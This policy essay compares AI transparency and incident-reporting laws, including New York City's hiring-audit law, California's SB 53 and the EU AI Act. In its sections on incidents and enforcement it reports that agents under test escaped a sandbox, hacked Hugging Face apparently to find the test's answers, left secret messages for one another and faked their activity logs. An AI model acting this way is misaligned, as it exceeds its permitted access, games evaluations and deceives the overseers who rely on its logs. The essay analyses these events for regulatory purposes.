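For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in autumn 2023 and look for the documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. The students covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

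The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use hiring software, or may give more weight to an interviewer's opinion, which takes the software outside the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, or it may never have heard of the law. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and not published it. Some employers may have posted a report where no one would look, and others may email their notices only after someone applies, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no posted report is breaking the law.

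If two employers use the same tool, but one ranks applicants by its score and the other treats the score as a minor factor, only the first has to publish an audit. Outsiders cannot check how either employer actually uses the score. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The researchers had reason to suspect that employers were hiding bad results, but could not prove it. Auditors in a companion study reported that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. One violation every day for a year costs at most $547,500, according to *Null Compliance*, and a federal discrimination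 case can cost much more.

Later reports look worse. By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier count less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios, one for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, and a single low ratio puts the audit in the 53%. Some employers do publish unflattering figures, but the 44 reports covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

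### What an applicant could do with a report

A rejected job applicant who finds the employer's audit will usually see a PDF with tables of selection rates and impact ratios. It may not explain that a lower ratio means a bigger gap between groups. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they collected explained enough to guide an applicant's decision.

The job applicant also has few decisions to make. DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. If the employer offers none, she can only decline to apply. Even if she could choose, she could not tell whether the software was fairer than the human recruiters, because no law makes employers disclose how biased their recruiters are.

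A lawyer could get more from the report, but only as a lead. The city lets employers pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so a report on one employer's website may include data on few or none of that employer's applicants. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool was for. About one report in six used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor used randomly generated scores.

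Missing data is the biggest problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by asking what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

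Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's pass rate would be 270 out of 1,400, or 19%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it passed them all, the ratio would be 1.60. The published figure would be 0.90 in both cases. Under the first, worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They admit that this assumption is extreme. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

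Local Law 144 has had some effect inside companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. Fung and colleagues distinguish between a policy that has effects and an effective policy, which advances its purpose. An employer that goes back to human recruiters has changed its behaviour, but nobody knows whether it now discriminates less.

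### The Comptroller's audit

An applicant can also complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

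The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results. The violations are described as potential because nobody has fully investigated them. The department did not use the expert help available from the city's technology office.

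The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, so all of them had posted something, and the review did not cover employers that had posted no report. Without the students and the civil liberties lawyers, the department would have had to find the companies itself, because the city keeps no central collection of audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains from strict enforcement, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. It refused to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. Wright and colleagues had written that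 the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the audit, such enforcement is allowed and rare.

A system that waits for complaints depends on applicants, who know least about how they were assessed. Without a notice, an applicant can complain only if she already suspects that software scored her. New York's next step is *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study and a report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 the state's Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use, so an applicant who receives the notice has a specific prohibition to rely on.

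### Why labels are a poor model

Similar weaknesses appear in laws on training data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three "disclosure fallacies", using the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the data behind generative AI. Bommasani, a co-author, also worked on the California report that shaped SB 53.

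The mismatch between a law's goal and the facts it requires developers to disclose has been called the specification gap. A person who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her data needs to look herself up, but under AB 2013 she can learn only whether the data includes personal information. An employer concerned about bias also learns little from the training data summary about how the model will treat applicants. Developers can correct for skewed data during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model.

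Disclosure laws can require more than anyone checks. Shen and colleagues cite a 1994 US government sample in which 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content on nutrition labels, which campaigners often treat as the model for AI disclosure. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general could probably sue under its unfair competition law, for up to $2,500 per violation, but such cases take a lot of staff time and the state government has little expertise in AI. Consumer protection law lets attorneys general police both present and catastrophic harms by pursuing false claims about bias as well as about weapons, but they would need specialists to recognise either.

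Even accurate and well-policed disclosures can leave companies' behaviour unchanged, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may be overwhelmed by detail, as home buyers are when a US federal mortgage comes with 50 disclosure forms, or they may have no better option because every product on the market has the same fault. Disclosure rules can also backfire. When a new US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because naming sesame unnecessarily is less risky for a company than leaving it out. AI developers could similarly declare that their data may contain everything.

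Shen and colleagues conclude that "[d]isclosures aimed at addressing too many things may cause confusion," which counts against a single report for every harm. They prefer each disclosure to serve one clear goal. But they also recommend a common format and one website where all the companies file, which would suit a regime with both goals, as long as each goal had its own document.

### The people who do read them

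Shen and colleagues think lawmakers should design technical disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and charities, who can tell the public what matters. In *Disclosure by Design*, Norval, Cornelius and colleagues (2022) make the related complaint that technology companies' disclosures are often so technical and fragmented that only experts can use them.

The people who write about system cards are mostly specialists. Mowshowitz writes long commentaries on them, Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports, and Charnock and colleagues based their list partly on what developers already put in the cards. None of them is an employer choosing a hiring tool. Employers and vendors may well read the cards without writing about them, but they have little reason to read a card in which bias takes up three pages out of hundreds or has no heading.

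In New York, too, specialists have done nearly all the useful reading. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting the figures, mostly with software and sometimes by hand. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which removed the earlier figures from the site. The researchers published their results as a searchable public data set. They recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcement agency in a standard machine-readable format, and that the agency keep every version online. Wright and colleagues also recommend defining the covered tools by what they do, so that any system that turns an application into a score or a ranking needs an audit, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. That change would help applicants more than a better-written report, because it would determine which employers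 have to publish one.

### What to publish and what to restrict

Some results of weapons tests are dangerous to publish. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade checks on DNA orders, and a full account of the requests that worked on the early version would help the people those checks are meant to stop. Publishing an impact ratio carries no such risk, and the ratio is useful only if applicants, or the lawyers and campaigners who act for them, can see it. If employers sent their ratios to the city in confidence, applicants would have to rely on a department that found one problem where auditors found 17.

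Publication can also work against both goals, because a company that must publish bad news has a reason not to look for it. Employers who fear a lawsuit may skip the bias audit. Charnock and colleagues quote the same worry about developers, who may examine their internal practices less closely if they have to reveal what they find. Confidential reports reduce this problem, but only the officials who receive them can notice errors. Because New York's hiring audits were public, students and civil liberties lawyers could show that they were failing. Outsiders could not tell if the quarterly summaries held by California's emergency office were just as poor, unless the state or the developers gave an evaluator such as METR enough access to check.

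## Incident reports, verification and penalties

California's Office of Emergency Services learns from the quarterly summaries how a developer rates the risks of its own internal models. The office depends on reports of "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 defines, to learn that something has gone wrong. The first serious case to test the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers during an internal test. A state official later said that OpenAI had not been required to report the break-in.

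### What California requires developers to report

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, in the law's narrow sense, turns into real harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
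- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

Only the item on deception can give the state a warning before anyone gets hurt. If a spy copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft until it injured someone.

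Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

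Members of the public can use the same channel, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports. That could matter because the victim sometimes learns of an incident before the developer does. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after the company they had attacked told it, days later.

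The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) points out that the state may redact even these copies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, the summary can include very little without revealing which companies were involved.

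### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
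- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU definition, a single death is enough for a serious incident, and there is no billion-dollar damage threshold. A biased hiring tool can also cause a serious incident, because EU law against discrimination protects a fundamental right. But the definition requires harm, or at least a breach of the law. If a model deceived its developer and the developer stopped it before either occurred, California might require a report and the EU probably would not.

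The Act uses this definition in two reporting duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets the deadlines for one of them.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
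| AI Act, Article 55, with the code's deadlines | Developers of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Vendors of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | August 2026 in the original Act; the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring to as late as December 2027 |

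The code's five-day deadline goes further than Article 3(49), which does not mention hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

While testing how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI switched off the usual safety filters and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently because they had reasoned that the answers to the test might be there. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR. There is no sign that anyone was injured, which rules out three of the four items on California's list and leaves the one on deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the fullest account of the legal side.

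In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through that item condition by condition. (This is Mackenzie Arnold, not Zachary Arnold, who argued for a single regime with Toner.) Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They found it hardest to argue that the break-in showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it did limited damage and was far from causing mass injury.

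KQED reads the law as excluding the break-in because it happened during a safety evaluation. That reading seems too broad, since the exclusion covers a test designed to bring out deception and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena also read the exclusion more narrowly.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings came out later that month. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, so the argument that OpenAI owed a report is stronger now than when Snow spoke. The state could still argue that the attack didn't meet the condition about catastrophic risk.

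Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether to report, but officials usually need the report to find those things out.

The EU's definition fits the break-in awkwardly too. A site that hosts models is probably not critical infrastructure. If the agents reached personal data, OpenAI may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. However, KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could answer that the Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, but that would not settle the matter because only one of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues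 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

KQED, Mission Local, and Arnold and Llerena mention no report to the EU's AI Office. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The public found out because Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI did so five days later. SB 53 did not require either company to disclose it publicly.

### Chatbots and self-harm

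On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and that OpenAI falsely assured users it was safe. By November at least eight states had sued, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

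Even if the allegations are true, these deaths are not a catastrophe under SB 53, because no single incident killed or injured more than 50 people. The item on loss of control requires only one death, though. The Legislature did not define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that talks a user toward suicide despite its safeguards has escaped its developer's control. I doubt that a court would accept this, since the company can still retrain the model or switch it off.

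The EU's definition covers a death linked to a chatbot much more easily, because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The developer would have to report the death to the AI Office, and the code sets a ten-day deadline. The developer would usually not report it directly to national authorities, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a death in Florida would count, because Article 55 does not state where an incident has to happen.

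No incident report on these cases seems to be public. Most of what Americans know about them, including Adam Raine's flagged messages, came from lawsuits.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

If an auditor found that the hypothetical hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.70 for women, SB 53 would not require anyone to report it, because the finding is not on the law's list of reportable incidents and the vendor is not a frontier developer.

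In the EU, the vendor might have to report the problem to the national market surveillance authority, which would have to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. An employer that discovered the problem would have to tell the vendor and the authority. This is a good process, and it reaches people who know discrimination law. But it depends on the high-risk rules, so if the delay applies, vendors don't have to report yet and there are no reports to look for.

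Reporting could also fail at the first step. Article 3(49) requires a breach of the law, and a low ratio is only evidence of one, so a vendor could wait for a court to decide. Arnold and Llerena found the same problem in California's definition, which requires someone to reach the conclusion before sending the facts. The deadline is also weak because it runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. A break-in has a date and a victim who notices it, but a biased tool produces thousands of ordinary-looking rejections. A vendor that never calculates the ratio may not become aware of the bias, in which case the deadline never starts to run.

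An incident system therefore cannot replace regular measurement of hiring tools. It can only catch what the measurement turns up.

### One intake for both kinds of report

Public collections of AI incidents already include both kinds of harm. The non-profit AI Incident Database lists biased software and deaths linked to chatbots alongside security failures. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting format with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. So a shared form is feasible. But the existing collections rely largely on news coverage, and journalists seldom hear about a failed test inside a laboratory or a skewed selection rate.

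The break-in is the best argument for a single intake with a low threshold. It harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, and it was also a warning about agents that escape control. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI agents also got into other systems, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information, which would be an ordinary privacy harm. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that this is the company's own count of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If none of these incidents injured anyone, SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report them, even though an official would want to know about a run of 80.

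Arnold and Llerena want lower thresholds for this reason. They would require a report when the information is likely to change what officials or the public think about the risk, and would include unexpected events and security failures that caused no harm. To limit the burden, they would require fast reporting only for the worst incidents. For others, a company could send a simple notice, then a full account once it had dealt with the problem, and it could anonymise and combine some reports. Their article is about frontier developers, but an office could use the same two-step procedure for a vendor.

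Sorting could keep most serious warnings from getting lost among ordinary complaints. In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 20 are early signs of a catastrophic risk. Its sorting catches 19 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others, about 200 reports. Security specialists then read about 219 reports to find the 19 that matter, which a small team could manage. The missed report is more worrying, and the office could reduce that danger by sending all reports from frontier developers straight to the specialists.

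Ranking by severity could also lead the office to neglect present harms. If it ranks all reports by deaths and dollars, a biased hiring tool will come near the bottom, much as the EU dropped discrimination from its list of systemic risks. The office would need to sort reports by type of harm before ranking them by severity, and set aside staff time for each type. Secrecy rules would also need to differ by type. SB 53 exempts every report from public records requests, and the Legislature's reason, that a report could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident, does not apply to a hiring tool's selection rates.

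SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict and is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer can then comply with the federal rule alone. The Legislature could write a similar clause for reports of discrimination, but the current clause does not cover them.

### How California checks a developer's claims

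SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, from misleading people about compliance with a safety framework. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

A large developer can also face a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Large developers have yearly revenue of more than $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

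The first public accusation came a few weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and its framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety work. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place.

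OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained its meaning in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and used substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

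I think the critics have the stronger argument on one point. SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith, but not for a company that fails to follow its framework. If a court found that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief to the contrary would not obviously protect it. A company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The harder problem is that developers write the frameworks themselves, so a company that expects lawsuits has a strong incentive to make the next version vaguer.

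The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. None of the press accounts of SB 53's first year reports a penalty under the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in under older laws, claiming unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised to monitor its tests closely but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mostly with already public material. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court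 has ruled yet.

The older laws let Bonta seek more than SB 53 does. Their penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and a judge to order changes in how the company tests models. Under SB 53, the only remedy against a developer that misleads people is a penalty.

Florida's suit over ChatGPT uses much the same legal tools. PPC Land (2026) lists its grounds as deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Two attorneys general have sued over very different harms, a hack by escaped agents and a chatbot that allegedly encouraged self-harm, on the theory that a company endangered people and misled them about safety. The same officials and laws can already serve both goals in enforcement, more than in any other part of a disclosure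 regime.

Enforcement still requires evidence. After the break-in, several states asked OpenAI for information about it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine it only on terms that OpenAI agreed to. According to Mission Local, their review covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed odd activity as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded. Their report is the best available account of what the agents did, but nobody can use it to judge what OpenAI knew and when.

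OpenAI now wants a stricter law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In August it asked California to require that models be monitored during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal covers monitoring, so the Legislature would still have to decide who is told about the findings.

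### Whistleblowers

A regulator that cannot inspect a company has to rely partly on the company's employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports either a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to investigate.

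The protection has some force. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

But only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. A product engineer who sees faked test results does not have these special rights, and neither does a member of a fairness team who finds that a model gives women lower scores.

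Both can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a breach of the law. That may be enough for the fairness tester, because hiring discrimination is illegal. The engineer has less protection if the danger involves no breach of the law. A regime for both goals could, at very little cost to the state, protect anyone at a developer, vendor or employer who reports a covered harm, whatever their job title.

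### Whether one agency could have the expertise

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as a bargain. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. The guide recommends that, after the first year, California strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to sort incoming incident information as a choice the state has yet to make. So far the state has built much more of the system for disclosure than for verification.

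The break-in shows how specialised the work is. To decide whether a report was due, an official had to judge whether agents had deceived their developer and whether that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena list the questions anyone would need answered first, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long the company took to notice. They doubt that states have the resources or expertise to lead on matters of national security, and expect the federal government to lead instead. They think evidence is mostly wasted if it stays in a state office with little authority.

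To judge the hiring tool, an investigator instead needs to understand selection rates, missing data and what an employer may lawfully require of applicants. New York's consumer agency missed most of the potential violations in the hiring audits it checked, and it did not use the city's technical experts. This suggests that a general office may not ask for help when it needs it.

Recruiting is another obstacle. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project, Dean Ball, has gone to OpenAI. The state is hiring from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees, and it would also need to hire a different set of specialists if it wanted the same office to understand employment discrimination.

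Outside auditors could supply some of what agencies lack. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for auditing AI systems and models against state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. The framework is not limited to frontier models, so the same registry could list a firm that tests whether models help with weapons and one that calculates impact ratios. Another September law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. SB 53 does not require such outside checks of frontier developers, so on this point California has a stronger rule for the present harm.

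A single agency could plausibly receive the reports, keep the registry and notice when a company isn't reporting as it should. Investigation is better left to existing regulators, much as Bommasani and colleagues suggested. In California, the Civil Rights Department would investigate a discriminatory hiring tool. No regulator yet has an equivalent role for an escaped AI agent, because the Office of Emergency Services can receive a report about one but has no power under SB 53 to make the company answer questions.

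## Three ways to join the two goals in law

Governments have tried or drafted all three arrangements that people call "one regime": one report for every harm, one law with separate duties, and separate laws that share some parts. The closest examples are, respectively, an international questionnaire, the EU's AI Act and California's statutes. For different reasons, none of them yet gives both the rejected applicant and the weapons official what they need.

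### One report on every harm

The best example of a single report is the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened on 7 February 2025. It lets organisations describe how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 for companies that develop advanced AI. Organisations answer questions about severe risks and security, and also about harmful bias and privacy.

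Nobody has to file. The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name and does not review or verify any of them.

The OECD published 19 reports in the first round, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and later analysed 20. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed reports. So did NTT, Salesforce, Fujitsu, advisory firms, and research and educational institutions, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD announcement reposted by the business group EACCNY. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* examines what the filers wrote about risk management, transparency, governance, labelling AI-generated content and safety research. Many described increasingly sophisticated testing, including deliberate attempts to make their own models misbehave.

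Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, reports that the answers vary widely, partly because the form has so little structure. Brookings, a Washington think tank, studied the first round using the reports, surveys and interviews. It found that the loose format attracted many kinds of organisation and that filers benefited internally from writing the reports. But the format made the reports hard to compare, and their intended audience was unclear. Brookings recommended choosing an audience and strengthening verification.

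A company can truthfully answer a question about bias by describing its method without giving a result. That doesn't help a rejected applicant, who needs one employer's selection rates. The official also learns little, because the large developers already describe their weapons tests at much greater length in their system cards.

These weaknesses don't prove that a combined report must be shallow. The OECD's form is voluntary, unverified and loosely structured, and any of those could explain the results. A mandatory form with fixed questions would produce better answers. But fixed questions have to be specific, and the ones about weapons would differ from the ones about hiring. Suppose a law required five facts about each of ten kinds of harm, or 50 answers per product. The developer could not supply selection rates and the employer could not supply weapons tests, so both would hand in forms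 full of gaps. Readers would struggle to tell whether an answer was left blank honestly or to hide something, the kind of confusion Shen and colleagues warned about.

A form that showed each company only the questions it could answer would solve this problem, but it would amount to separate duties combined in one document.

The OECD, by contrast, announced a streamlined second version of its reporting framework in March 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. IT-Online reports that the new version should make filing easier for small and medium-sized firms. More vendors may therefore take part, which would help with present harms. But specialists will probably learn less about the most capable models from a shorter form.

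### One law with separate duties

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and separate duties for companies that sell or use high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications.

Under the high-risk rules, the vendor of the hypothetical hiring tool would have to manage the tool's risks, examine its data for possible bias, write technical documentation and register the tool in an EU database. Its instructions to employers would have to explain, where appropriate, how the tool performs for particular groups. The employer would have to assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant could ask what part the tool played in the decision.

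In most respects, this would give her more than New York City's law does, but nobody would have to publish an impact ratio. The vendor would assess its own tool, because the Act does not require an outside assessor for hiring software. Most private employers would also not have to do the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which applies mainly to public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance.

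The main connection between the two sets of duties is that a model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. The developer does not have to share its record of how it looked for bias in the training data, though. The Act requires a vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the vendor needs, but a small vendor has little leverage over a frontier developer.

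The duties also start at very different times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that vendors need were late. In early 2026 the Parliament and the member states both backed fixed dates for the delay. With those dates, the timetable is:

- 2 August 2025: duties begin for developers of general-purpose models, including models with systemic risk
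- 2 August 2026: the Commission can fine those developers (the original Act would also have started the duties for hiring tools on this date)
- 2 August 2027: developers must bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line
- 2 December 2027: duties begin for hiring tools and similar uses
- 2 August 2028: duties begin for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices

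On this timetable, developers of the most capable models will have had duties for 28 months before a vendor of hiring software has any. Separate statutes can be delayed too, so the delay is not really a fault of the design. But legislators who agree to vote for both sets of duties together should know that one set may take effect later than the other. The hiring rules were probably easier to postpone because they affect many thousands of companies, each of which can ask for more time.

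The Act also splits enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises models, and national authorities, which supervise hiring tools. The high-risk rules have no track record yet, so the Act is evidence that a legislature can pass both sets of duties at once, but not that regulators can make them work together.

### Separate laws with shared parts

California has SB 53 for catastrophic risk and several other rules that deal with present harms.

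| Rule | Who must act | What others can learn | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks and test summaries on catastrophic risk; incident reports, in confidence | Attorney general |
| AB 2013, since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI | A public summary of the training data | No named agency; probably the attorney general, through unfair competition law |
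| Civil Rights Council's employment rules, since October 2025 | Employers and their agents | Nothing public; employers must keep records for four years | Civil Rights Department, and applicants in court |
| Privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, with compliance due by January 2027 | Businesses above a certain size that use software in place of human judgement for important decisions | A notice before use, and an explanation on request | Privacy agency and attorney general |

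These laws have few parts in common. A 2024 statute, AB 2885, gave California's laws a single definition of artificial intelligence. The attorney general can act under several of them. The state's new registry of auditors is open to those who check models and those who check hiring tools, and Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track it, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But the laws don't share a definition of an incident or a reporting channel, and no office is responsible for comparing what developers and employers report.

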